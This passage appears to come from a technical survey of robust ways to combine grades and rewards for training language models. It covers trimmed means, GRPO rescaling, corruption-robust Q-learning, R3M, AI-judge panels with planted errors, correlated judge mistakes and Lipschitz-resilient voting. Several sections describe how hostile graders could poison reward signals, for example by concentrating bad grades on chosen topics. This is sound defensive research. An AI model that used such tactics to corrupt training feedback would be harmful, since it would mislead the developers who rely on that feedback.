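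Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that ties hurt training. They trained two small language models with rewards from AI judges, which either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, ratings led to a higher average in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed less often with the verdicts of the larger models used as the standard. Many of the differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Still, the results suggest that a more accurate score isn't always a better reward, so a developer can't judge a trimmed reward by its accuracy alone.

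GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem. If seven answers in a group have equal scores and the eighth is lower, the eighth gets a rescaled reward of −√7, or about −2.65, whether it trails by three points or a tenth of a point. GRPO's small added constant matters only for tiny gaps. Suppose all eight answers deserve a 7 and honest graders give them a 7, but a tenth of grades are planted zeros. With panels of five and the Olympic mean, exactly one of the eight panels contains two or more zeros in 36% of groups, and GRPO then strongly penalizes an answer that is as good as the rest. Trimming still helps by making errors rarer, since no error gets through in 51% of groups, compared with 1.5% under the plain mean. But GRPO's rescaling can undo any reduction in the size of the errors.

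### Trimming a history of rewards

Maity and Mitra trim rewards over time. Their version of Q-learning keeps a table whose entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. In each round, the learner observes one reward and one next state for every state-action pair. An adversary who knows everything may change all the rewards in a round to any values, but in at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far.

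Ordinary Q-learning has no protection against this. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives a reward of −1. If an adversary replaces 5% of the rewards for left with −39 and 5% of the rewards for right with 39, the averages become −1 and 1, and the learner goes right.

The robust version does three things for each pair in each round.

1. **Filtering.** It applies Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean, the variant that clips extreme values, to all the rewards it has seen for the pair. Call the result r̂.
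2. **Thresholding.** If r̂ is further from zero than a set limit, the algorithm cuts it back to the limit. Let R be a bound on the size of true rewards. The limit is 2R in early rounds, and later R plus the largest error the filter should make.
3. **Updating.** With step size η and discount factor ρ, it replaces Q(s, a) with (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r̂ + ρ × the highest Q in the next state].

The second step limits the estimates because the proof needs them to always stay bounded, and the filter works only with high probability. With enough data, the limit almost never has an effect.

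After T rounds, with high probability, the largest error in the table is at most of order

R/((1 − ρ)^(5/2) × √T) + R√ε/(1 − ρ)

if we ignore logarithms and a term for the starting values that shrinks as 1/T. The first part matches the best known results without corruption. The second part doesn't shrink, and Maity and Mitra conjecture that no algorithm can avoid it. With a single state and action, the task reduces to estimating a mean, where an error of order √ε is unavoidable.

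The guarantee is weak on a bounded scale. With ε = 0.04 and ρ = 0.9, its second part is 2R times an unspecified constant, while true values lie between −10R and 10R. If the software rejects rewards outside the range from −R to R, and rounds are corrupted at random, the bias of ordinary Q-learning is at most 2εR/(1 − ρ), or 0.8R. The robust algorithm is therefore mainly useful when honest rewards have no known limit, which is the reason Maity and Mitra give for not using a range check.

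It also needs many past rewards for every pair. With 1,000 pairs, 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 0.05, the filter's two cut-offs cross until it has about 1,000 rewards for a pair, even without corruption. (The paper relies on the filter after only 43, so its constants need correcting.) For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action, and hardly any answer occurs twice. The paper is purely theoretical. It lists as next steps lower bounds, learning from one pair at a time, and replacing the table with a function that generalises across pairs. Using the method on language models would require the last of these.

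### Comparisons have no scale to trim

Many preference data sets contain one choice per pair of outputs, so there is nothing to trim. Even if several people compare the same pair, their choices are yes/no votes, and trimming never changes which output has the majority.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong choices as rare outliers instead. Their method, R3M, starts from the Bradley–Terry model and adds a correction cᵢ to each comparison. If a person chose output w over output l, the model gives that choice the probability

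σ(r(w) − r(l) + cᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A large correction means that the choice may say little about the rewards. R3M fits the rewards and corrections together by minimising, over all comparisons, the sum of

−log σ(r(w) − r(l) + cᵢ) + λ|cᵢ|

The penalty λ|cᵢ| keeps most corrections at exactly zero. For fixed rewards, the best correction has a simple formula:

cᵢ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − [r(w) − r(l)])

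The algorithm computes this, takes a training step on the reward model, and repeats, which adds almost no computing cost.

With λ = 0.1, log(1/λ − 1) is about 2.2. The correction is then zero if the reward model scores the chosen output 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 5.2 if the chosen output scores 3 points lower. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in rewards has size 0.05 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. R3M caps this size at λ, so the values become 0.05 and 0.10. R3M therefore works more like clipping than dropping, since a suspicious choice still has a limited influence.

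Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most proportional to (s + m)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, s is the number of corrupted ones and m is the number of possible prompt–answer pairs. As n grows, the error vanishes if the corrupted share s/n falls to zero, but it need not vanish if a tenth of all choices stay wrong. The theorem doesn't show that R3M beats ordinary training. As printed, it uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that level, raising a correction always increases the penalty more than it improves the fit, so every correction is zero and R3M becomes the same as ordinary training.

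The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. The researchers report that R3M always beat standard training in three simulated robot tasks with three kinds of artificial error. They also combined it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The combination outperformed plain DPO on dialogue and summarisation in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and an AI judge. But R3M treats any choice the reward model can't explain as a possible error, including honest choices by people with unusual needs.

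### Who grades which outputs

With random assignment, a developer can calculate from the share of bad graders in the pool how many outputs trimming should protect. If a share ε of a large pool is bad and n graders are drawn at random, the probability that at most g of them are bad is

the sum over k = 0, …, g of C(n, k) × εᵏ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k graders from n. With 10% bad graders and panels of five, dropping one grade at each end covers 91.9% of outputs. Dropping four at each end from panels of twenty trims the same share and covers 95.7%. The median of five covers 99.1%, so heavier trimming can achieve more than quadrupling the panel, though with a larger loss of precision. In GRPO, an error in one panel affects the whole group. All eight panels in a group are covered in 51% of groups with five graders and 70% with twenty.

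These figures don't hold if attackers can choose what they grade. Suppose 10,000 outputs receive five grades each, and 5,000 of the 50,000 grades (10%) are bad. If the bad grades fall at random, about 815 outputs receive two or more. Attackers who coordinate can instead place two on each of 2,500 outputs, three on each of 1,666 (which also defeats the median), or all five on each of 1,000. Attackers are unlikely to spread their effort evenly, since most will care about only a few topics.

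A platform that lets graders skip tasks can unintentionally let bad graders concentrate on one topic. If that topic makes up a twentieth of all outputs, graders who do a tenth of the work could supply every grade in it. Assigning tasks at random and preventing graders from skipping them freely is therefore as important as the trimming rule. The guarantee for robust Q-learning similarly assumes that an adversary can corrupt only a limited share of each state-action pair's history. If the adversary could concentrate the same total amount of corruption on one pair, it would control that pair's entry in the table.

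The calculation doesn't apply to a fixed panel of AI judges either. If the same five models grade every output, they aren't drawn at random, and two judges with the same bias will both be wrong whenever an output triggers it.

### Dropping outputs instead of grades

When judges disagree, a developer can also ignore the whole output instead of just the extreme grades. *Judging the Judges* tested this with two judges, a panel too small to trim, since dropping one grade at each end would leave none. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and both judges rated every answer against a list of criteria.

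The rule measures the gap between the two ratings as a share of the scale. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the answer's reward becomes the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. Its rescaled reward is then zero, so the answer has no direct effect on training. In some runs, the researchers also replaced the plain average of the ratings with a weighted one. They computed each judge's expected rating from the probabilities it gave to the ratings from 1 to 5, and gave more weight to judges whose probabilities were concentrated on few ratings.

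The table shows scores on the English part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with a threshold of 0.30. The untrained model scored 0.257. Models trained with a single judge scored 0.296 when the judge was Gemini, 0.338 when it was DeepSeek and 0.339 when it was GPT-4o-mini.

| Judges and reward | All answers kept | Disputed answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
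| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average | not reported | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted average | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Dropping disputed answers improved the score in both direct comparisons, and the best combination of judges scored higher than any judge used alone. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five training runs.

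Other results in the paper make the benefit of dropping less certain. When the model was trained on a plain average of DeepSeek's and GPT-4o-mini's ratings, it did worse than with either judge alone, even with dropping. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and the second judge only helped decide which answers to drop, the score rose only from 0.339 to 0.342. GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark. When the researchers had a model from another family regrade the same answers, the best combination stayed first, but the plain average with dropping fell behind training with DeepSeek alone.

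The score also varied with the threshold. In a test on 1,000 questions with Gemini and DeepSeek, it was 0.314 without dropping, 0.273 when the rule dropped 2% of answers, and 0.330 when it dropped about 5%. It seems unlikely that dropping 2% hurts while dropping 5% helps, so some of the difference probably comes from variation between training runs. The confidence intervals for HealthBench don't measure that variation because they come from resampling the questions.

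In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers because the graders disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One dropped answer contradicted an explicit criterion about a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek's low rating was right by the stated criteria, but the rule dropped the answer, so the rating could not be used to discourage it in training.

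When only one grader correctly flags a problem, as the pharmacist did by giving 0 to the answer with a tenfold overdose, dropping the output is still safer than trimming. Trimming discards the 0, so training may favour the answer, whereas a dropped answer has no effect. The researchers acknowledge that dropping outputs may remove cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem, so that those cases do nothing to discourage the behaviour.

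Trimming handles hostile graders better than dropping disputed answers does. A single hostile grader can't move an Olympic mean outside the range of the honest grades, but can make any answer look disputed by giving it one extreme grade. If a tenth of the pool is hostile, 41% of panels of five contain at least one hostile grader. These graders could remove the good answers they grade on a topic from training and leave the mediocre ones.

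### No direct test of trimmed grades

A limited search found no experiment comparing a language model trained on the trimmed mean of its grades with the same model trained on the ordinary mean. The evidence for trimming as a reward signal is therefore indirect.

The most similar work is *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses medians to decide how strongly DPO should enforce each comparison. Three AI models, each given three different prompts, estimated the size and certainty of the difference between two answers. The researchers took the median over each model's three prompts, which for three values equals the Olympic mean, and then a plain average over the models. *SP2DPO* illustrates the benefit with estimates of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90, whose mean is 0.34 and median is 0.06.

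They applied this to about 60,000 comparisons and trained several small models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, three of these models scored slightly lower with the full method than with ordinary DPO with a tuned setting. The length-adjusted win rates were 6.8% against 7.5%, 41.0% against 41.1% and 34.2% against 34.8%. Since He and colleagues didn't compare the median with a mean over the same prompts, these figures don't show whether the median helped. Their appendix lists a trimmed mean over the models as an option they didn't test.

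A direct comparison would probably be affordable. In *Judging the Judges*, a training run with two judges and 6,400 answers cost $4.46 in judge fees and took about an hour on eight graphics processors. Five judges at similar prices would cost around $11 per run. A developer could train the same model several times on the plain mean of the judges' grades and several times on the Olympic mean of the same judges' grades, with and without planted grades, and have a different model evaluate the results.

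## What tests on panels of AI judges found

Three studies from 2026 test the step before training that combines a panel's scores into one number. They deliberately add bad scores and measure how far the combined score moves from a trusted reference, or how many wrong decisions result. In the largest study, Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with a statistic related to the median and argue against the trimmed mean.

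### Three judges with planted errors

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which range from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The reference scores came from three datasets:

- HelpSteer2, where people had graded 1,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had graded 1,000 answers from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
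- HelpSteer3, where people had compared pairs of answers in several languages. The researchers had the judges score both answers and used the difference, from −4 to 4. The paper gives the size of this sample as 2,017 in one place and 100 in another.

The researchers formed four panels of three judges, with 21 to 89 billion parameters in total per panel. They used four methods to replace a judge's scores for an answer with bad ones, at fixed rates from 0% to 50%.

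| Corruption | What replaces the judge's scores | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | A parser failure |
| Inverted | The mirror image of the reference, so that 1 becomes 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 | A hostile judge |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score on each attribute, at random | A judge that confuses attributes |
| Far outliers | The reference plus 10 plus a heavy-tailed random error | A parser that picks up the wrong number |

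The tests compared the mean, the median of each attribute's scores and the geometric median. If each judge's scores for an answer are plotted as a point with one coordinate per attribute, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points.

Suppose two judges rate an answer (4, 3) and (3, 4) for helpfulness and correctness, and a parser failure turns the third judge's scores into (0, 0). The two sound judges average (3.5, 3.5). With the failed scores included, the mean is (2.33, 2.33), the median of each attribute gives (3, 3), and the geometric median is about (3.21, 3.21). If the failed scores were (−100, −100), the geometric median would not change, because only the direction of a distant point affects it.

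No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the software starts from the mean and improves it step by step. Each step takes a new average in which every judge's weight is 1 divided by the distance between that judge's ratings and the current estimate. In the example, the first step gives the failed judge a little over half the weight of each sound judge and moves the estimate from 2.33 to 2.75 on both attributes. Repeating the step brings the estimate to 3.21 and takes almost no computation.

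The geometric median also comes with a simple guarantee, which Acharya and colleagues take from earlier work by Stanislav Minsker. If at least a share 1 − ε of the judges' points lie within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε)

of it, wherever the other points are. With one bad judge among three, the factor is 1.15. It grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

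When each judge gives a single grade, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With three judges, the median is also the Olympic mean. The proposal therefore differs from ordinary trimming only when the judges score several attributes or the panel has more than four members.

### What the planted errors did

On a bounded scale, the geometric median had its clearest advantage over the mean when scores were corrupted with random extremes. With 30% of HelpSteer2 scores corrupted, the panel with 38 billion parameters had a root mean square error of about 1.45 under the mean and 1.18 under the geometric median, a 19% reduction. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 at the same corruption rate. That comparison somewhat favors the panel, because a single judge has no other scores to offset a corrupted one.

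When the errors were zeros and inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median stayed within 0.3 points of each other for the panel with 89 billion parameters. Acharya and colleagues say this is because such errors happen not to shift the mean, as would be the case if the bad scores fell in the middle of the scale. But a zero is at the end of the scale, so this can't be the whole explanation.

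The small size of the panels offers a better explanation. Suppose an answer deserves a 3, sound judges give it exactly 3, and each of three scores has a 0.3 probability of being replaced by a 0. In 22% of panels at least two scores are 0, so the median is 0, which is three points too low. The mean is one point too low for each zero. The root mean square error is then 1.39 for the median and 1.20 for the mean, although the median is closer on average (0.65 points too low, compared with 0.90). If the probability is only 0.1, the median does better on both measures, with a root mean square error of 0.50 against 0.60. A panel of three can outvote only one bad judge, so the benefit of any robust rule shrinks quickly as the corruption rate rises.

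The largest errors came from the far outliers. On HelpSteer2 at a corruption rate of 40%, the error was about 4,951 for the mean and about 9.2 for the geometric median. The scale runs from 0 to 4, so errors of either size are possible only if the software accepts scores far outside it. A check that rejects such scores would catch nearly all of these outliers, since an outlier would pass only if its scores on all five attributes happened to fall within the scale. The check would also remove the "unbounded bias" that Acharya and colleagues prove for the mean.

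Without planted errors, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4% compared with the mean, and by 0.9% in the median case. In another test, the researchers replaced a varying share of the judges' scores with the reference plus normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.8). All three rules became more accurate as that share rose, which suggests that the judges' own scores were further from the reference than the replacements were. The mean did slightly better than the other two rules, as theory predicts when errors are unbiased and rarely large.

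### The case against the trimmed mean

Acharya and colleagues criticize trimming because it requires knowing what share of the grades is contaminated. This requirement hardly matters with three judges, because the only choices are to drop nothing or to drop one grade at each end. It matters more in larger panels, though a developer who doesn't want to choose a fraction to trim can use the ordinary median.

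They illustrate the problem with simulated judges, 30% of whom score every attribute 10 points too high. Their version of the trimmed mean drops only the 15% of judges whose scores are furthest from the sample mean. Half the biased judges remain and make up 15/85 of the average, which leaves a bias of about 1.8 points on each attribute, compared with 3 points for the plain mean. An ordinary trimmed mean that dropped 15% from each end of every attribute would leave a bias of about 2.1 points, because it would remove accurate scores at the bottom along with inflated ones at the top. Either version would do far better if it trimmed enough. The geometric median's total error over five attributes approached 0.29.

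The paper describes results for the trimmed mean only from this simulation. Its tests on real judges cover the mean, the median of each attribute and the geometric median. With three judges, however, the results for the median of each attribute also apply to the Olympic mean.

The other objection is that a rule that treats each attribute separately can miss a judge whose scores are odd only in combination. In the paper's example, four judges score two attributes from 0 to 5. Three give scores close to (2.5, 2.5) and the fourth gives (0, 5). Each of the fourth judge's scores is possible on its own, but one is the lowest for its attribute and the other is the highest, so an Olympic mean drops both.

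A different example supports the objection better. Suppose three judges score three attributes from 0 to 4, and each gives a 4 to a different attribute and a 0 to the others. The median of every attribute is 0, for a total of 0, although each judge's scores add up to 4. The geometric median is 1.33 on every attribute, for a total of 4. A developer can also avoid the problem by adding up each judge's scores first and trimming the totals. In the tests with random extremes, the median of each attribute did worse than the geometric median, but the two performed similarly under the other kinds of corruption.

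### How often judges fail without an attacker

A corruption rate of 30% is far above what the researchers observed in the judges. Parser failures affected an average of 0.59% of scores on HelpSteer2, 3.38% on HelpSteer3 and 0.0% on UltraFeedback. Failure rates differed widely between judges, and the smallest, Gemma with 4 billion parameters, failed on 33% of the HelpSteer3 sample.

If each judge fails independently at the average rate, a panel of three has at least one failure in 1.8% of cases on HelpSteer2 and 9.8% on HelpSteer3. The parser records a failure as a zero, and one zero removes a third of the score that the panel would otherwise give. Because the parser inserts the zero itself, the software can mark the score as missing and query the judge again, without needing a robust average. Robust averaging is more useful against bad scores that look valid, such as those from a judge that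 gives every answer top marks.

The experiments don't measure how much the geometric median helps with natural failures. The researchers removed the judges' own parser failures from the clean test and, in the other tests, replaced them with planted errors. They say the most important next step is a large test on naturally occurring failures, with an alignment task at the end.

### A persistent bad evaluator and a hostile majority

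*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which independent operators run language models for pay. Other operators run small models, called evaluators, that score the outputs, and the payment depends on the combined score. The study's five evaluators are text-similarity models that compare an output with a reference answer, so they are simpler than the judges in the previous study.

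Five language models each answered 200 questions and summarised 200 news articles, which gave 2,000 outputs. As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers measured how many words each output shared with the reference. Four evaluators' scores had correlations with this measure of 0.39 to 0.75. The fifth had a correlation of −0.49, so it tended to give better outputs lower scores.

| Combined score of five evaluators | Correlation, all outputs | Questions | Summaries |
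|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |
| Median | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |

Trimming worked well here even without an attacker. One evaluator was often far from the other four, and the rule dropped its score when that score was the highest or lowest. The trimmed mean recovered most of the difference between the mean and the best single evaluator, which had a correlation of 0.754. A developer with a few reference answers could have identified and removed the faulty evaluator, but trimming didn't require anyone to identify it. The measure of quality is crude, especially for summaries, since a good summary may use different words from the reference.

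The study's attack results look much less favourable. The table shows how the average payment to the language models' operators changes when four of the five evaluators are malicious and the network picks three evaluators at random for each output.

| Attack | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large errors | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
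| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trimmed mean and the median match because each panel has three members. With four malicious evaluators out of five, every panel includes at least two of them. If two malicious evaluators lower their scores and the third evaluator is honest, the honest score is usually the highest, so trimming drops it. That explains why the robust rules did worse than the mean against coordinated attacks. Random errors partly cancel out, so the middle score moved less than the mean.

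These figures don't show how trimming performs against a hostile minority, the case it is designed for. Tian and colleagues recommend robust rules as a default, and the correlations support that better than the attack table does. The adaptive weights barely differed from the mean because an evaluator gained weight whenever its score was within half the scale of the combined score. Since the average gap was 9% to 21% of the scale, most weights could rise to the permitted maximum.

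### Ten agents and a growing number of adversaries

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) shows more clearly where trimming stops working. It tests ten agents, all conventional classifiers that estimate the probability that network traffic is an attack. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest estimates. Wang compares it with the median and with weights learned from how much each agent improves the group's accuracy.

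The adversaries either always report a probability of 1% or invert the true answer. The table gives the share of attacks that the group missed, averaged over ten runs.

| Adversaries among ten agents | Strategy | Trimmed mean | Median | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | Always report 1% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | Invert the answer | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
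| 4 | Always report 1% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | Invert the answer | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | Always report 1% | 21.6% | 26.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | Invert the answer | 46.6% | 49.0% | 1.6% |

The trimmed mean missed hardly more attacks with two adversaries, the most it can drop at one end, than with none. With four it missed up to three times as many, and with five it failed badly. The gradual decline up to four is consistent with how trimming works. When there are four adversaries, two of their low reports remain among the six estimates averaged, but the honest agents are often confident enough to keep the average on the right side of the threshold.

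The learned weights did better than the trimmed mean in every row. The system learns them from correct labels, which a panel grading open-ended answers usually lacks, and reduces an agent's weight when the group is more accurate without that agent. An adversary who behaved well while the system learned the weights and attacked later could probably keep more influence. Wang reports that every method, including the learned weights, missed all attacks when six agents always reported 1%. The table shows the limits of trimming, but it has no column for the plain mean, so it doesn't show how much trimming improves on an ordinary average.

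### Judges that make the same mistake

All these rules depend on the bad scores being a minority. In the tests by Acharya and colleagues, the planted errors affected each judge separately, so a panel usually still had sound scores. Real judges may have been trained on overlapping text and share a bias toward confident or long answers. If so, an output that misleads one judge is likely to mislead the others.

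The effective panel size, N/(1 + (N − 1)γ), measures the loss, where γ is again the correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and γ = 0.5, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. With a hundred judges, it is still only 1.98.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent votes, and that better aggregation closed at most 11% of the resulting gap. In the formula above, an effective size of two for nine judges gives γ = 0.44.

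Acharya and colleagues find average correlations between their judges' scores of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Using the formula, they conclude that a panel from this pool, however large, is equivalent to at most about 2.0 independent judges on the HelpSteer datasets and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. But the formula applies to the correlation between the judges' errors, and scores also correlate because some answers are better than others. If true quality varies as much as each judge's error, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 even when the errors are independent.

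Two other results from the same study give better evidence of shared error. On HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, judges tended to be far from the reference score on the same answers, and their distances from it had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53. This measure ignores direction, so it also counts cases where one judge scores too high and another too low. As the panel grew from one judge to four, its error fell sharply up to three judges and then levelled off. Shared error would produce that pattern, though mistakes in the reference scores would contribute to it, since adding judges cannot average those away.

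Trimming can't remove an error that the whole panel shares. If every judge rates an answer two points too high, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all two points too high. With nine judges and γ = 0.5, we can treat half of each judge's error variance σ² as common to the panel. Averaging the nine ratings reduces the other half to about 0.056σ², for a total of 0.556σ². Removing the judges' separate errors completely would lower the total only to 0.5σ², a reduction of 10%.

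For the same reason, robust rules lose little precision when judges share errors. If three judges have independent, normally distributed errors, the median's typical error is 16% larger than the mean's. With γ = 0.5 it is only 4% larger, because neither rule changes the shared error. This probably helps explain why the geometric median did so little harm on clean data.

Shared mistakes also make hostile or misled majorities much more common. Suppose an answer misleads each of nine judges with probability 0.1. If the judges err independently, at least five are wrong together, and the median fails, on about 0.09% of answers. If instead, on half of all answers, either all nine are misled (with probability 0.1) or none is, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and a majority is wrong on 5% of answers. Under the same assumptions, a panel of three has a wrong majority on 6.4% of answers,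 so tripling the panel's size helps very little.

Acharya and colleagues extend their guarantee for the geometric median to correlated judges, but they acknowledge that it is uninformative for panels as small as those they test. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²N′), where N′ is the effective panel size and β is a safety margin below one half. Their panels have an effective size of about 1.5, which makes this lower limit negative for every permitted β.

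When most judges share a mistake, trimming discards the grade of the judge that is right, like the pharmacist's 0 in the earlier example. Suppose eight of nine judges overlook a gap in a proof and give it an 8, while the ninth gives it a 2. Suppose also that the other proofs in the same GRPO group are sound and get an 8 from every judge. With the ordinary mean, the flawed proof earns 7.33, less than the others. With the trimmed mean, every proof earns 8, so training does not discourage the gap.

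Weights based on agreement can make this worse over many outputs. Tian and colleagues pay evaluators more when their scores are close to the combined score, so an evaluator that often detects what the others miss would earn less. A developer can check for this by giving the panel answers with known faults and counting how many of the grades the rule drops are correct.

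## Other ways to limit the pull of bad grades

In the example of the flawed proof, trimming dropped the only correct grade because it was the lowest of nine. A developer can instead keep the extreme grades and limit their pull. Some methods also use information that one panel's grades don't contain, such as how each grader behaved in the past.

### Pulling extreme grades in

The Winsorised mean replaces each of the g lowest grades with the lowest remaining grade and each of the g highest with the highest remaining grade, then averages all n grades. In the earlier example, the ten grades are 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and the 0 is planted. With g = 1, the 0 becomes a 6 and the 9 becomes an 8, so the result is 7.1, compared with a trimmed mean of 7.125.

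With at most g bad grades, the Winsorised mean stays within the range of the honest grades, as the trimmed mean does. With more than g, it can end up further off than either the trimmed mean or the plain mean. If a second planted 0 replaces one of the 6s, the lowest grade only moves up to the other 0, while the 9 still comes down to an 8. The Winsorised mean is then 5.9, compared with 6.375 for the trimmed mean and 6.0 for the plain mean. The pulled-in grades also add little independent information. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, uses n − 2g − 1 degrees of freedom for the confidence interval, so these ten graders give the same number as eight would for a plain mean.

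Whether Winsorising helps an honest minority depends on the minority's size. Output A from the earlier example gets a 7 from 90% of people and a 0 from the rest, and a 10% rule turns all the zeros into 7s, as if nobody had objected. If 15% give a 0 instead, the cut-off is 0, so the Winsorised mean is 5.95, the same as the plain mean, while the 10% trimmed mean is 6.56.

Huber's estimator limits grades by distance instead of rank. It is the number T for which

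the sum of clip(xᵢ − T) over all grades = 0,

where clip leaves differences between −k and k unchanged and cuts larger ones back to −k or k. A very large k gives the mean, and as k approaches zero T approaches the median. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of his 1964 paper, showed that such intermediate estimators are the most robust for contaminated normal data, in the sense that their worst-case variance in large samples is smallest. His result assumes symmetric contamination, so it doesn't cover attackers who all push the same way.

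With k = 2, Huber's estimator gives 7.11 for the ten grades. The nine honest grades average 7.33, and the 0 pulls the result down by k/9, or 0.22. A second planted 0 in place of a 6 lowers it only to 7.0, so the developer doesn't have to guess the number of bad grades. But a bad grade always has some effect. If nine graders give a 7 and a hostile one gives a 0, the trimmed mean is exactly 7 and Huber's estimator gives 6.78. If a minority b of the n grades are bad, they can push the estimate at most bk/(n − b) outside the range of the honest grades.

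Output A also gets 6.78, since its grades have the same proportions. That is still above output B's 6.5, although A's welfare is only 6.3. Ranking the two correctly would require a k above 4.5, which would more than double an attacker's pull. With k = 2, a grade of 0 lowers A's score no more than a 4 would, so the estimator can't distinguish severe harm from moderate dissatisfaction.

### Limiting what one grader can do

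All these rules need several honest grades for each output. On a platform with millions of outputs, some will get only one grade, and it may come from a hostile user. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that removing any one grader changes no output's score by more than a chosen amount L, a property it calls L-Lipschitz resilience. With this property, b hostile graders can move a score by at most bL, even if nobody else graded the output. The mean and the median lack this property, because an output with a single grade receives that grade as its score.

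Their Quadratically Regularised Median, QRMed, is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − xᵢ| over all grades.

Each grade pulls z towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is. The first term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L, so one grader can move the score at most L from zero. Since zero is the default score, it makes sense to measure grades from a neutral point, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. With L = 0.5, the ten grades then give 7, which is their median. With L = 0.1, nine grades pull up and one pulls down, so the score is 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.8. If L is small, a small panel's score stays near the default even when the graders agree.

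The Lipschitz-Robustified Mean, LRMean, uses QRMed as an anchor:

1. Compute the centre c, which is QRMed with L/4 in place of L.
2. Compute the radius r = Ln/4, where n is the number of graders.
3. Move every grade below c − r up to c − r and every grade above c + r down to c + r, and average the results.

With L = 1, the ten grades have a centre of 6 and a radius of 2.5. The 0 becomes 3.5 and the 9 becomes 8.5, so the result is 6.9. If an output's only grade is a 10, LRMean gives 5.5.

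The radius grows with the panel, so with enough graders, LRMean stops changing any grades. Allouah and colleagues prove that LRMean equals the plain mean if all grades lie within Δ of the default and n is at least 8Δ/L. The centre then also lies within Δ of the default, so every grade is within 2Δ of the centre, and the radius is at least 2Δ. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a default of 5 and L = 1, this takes 40 graders. LRMean can be computed without knowing Δ.

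LRMean therefore limits each grader's influence without permanently replacing welfare with a different estimand. This protects outputs with few grades. Once 40 people have graded an output, one grader can change even the plain mean by at most 0.25. However, LRMean does not correct for a fixed share of bad grades in a large panel. With a large panel, it gives output A a score of 6.3, which is correct only if the zeros are honest.

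### Putting graders on a common scale

Graders who agree may still use different numbers, and rescaling each person's grades separately doesn't solve this when people grade different answers. Suppose one grader gives answers A, B and C grades of 1, 2 and 4, while another gives answers B, C and D grades of 2, 6 and 8. If we rescale each set to run from 0 to 1, C gets 1 from the first grader and 2/3 from the second. The scores differ only because the second grader also saw a better answer, D.

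Mehestan, the full algorithm in *Robust Sparse Voting*, corrects this with the outputs that graders have in common. After stretching, both graders place answers 2 and 3 two thirds apart, so they already use the same unit. The second grader's numbers are one third lower on both answers, so adding a third aligns them. The four answers then score 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3. For many graders, the algorithm works as follows:

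1. Stretch each grader's grades to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of graders who both gave different grades to the same two outputs, compare the gaps. Combine these ratios with LRMean to get each grader's scaling factor.
3. Combine the remaining differences in level with LRMean to get each grader's shift.
4. Apply the factors and shifts, then combine the grades for each output with QRMed.

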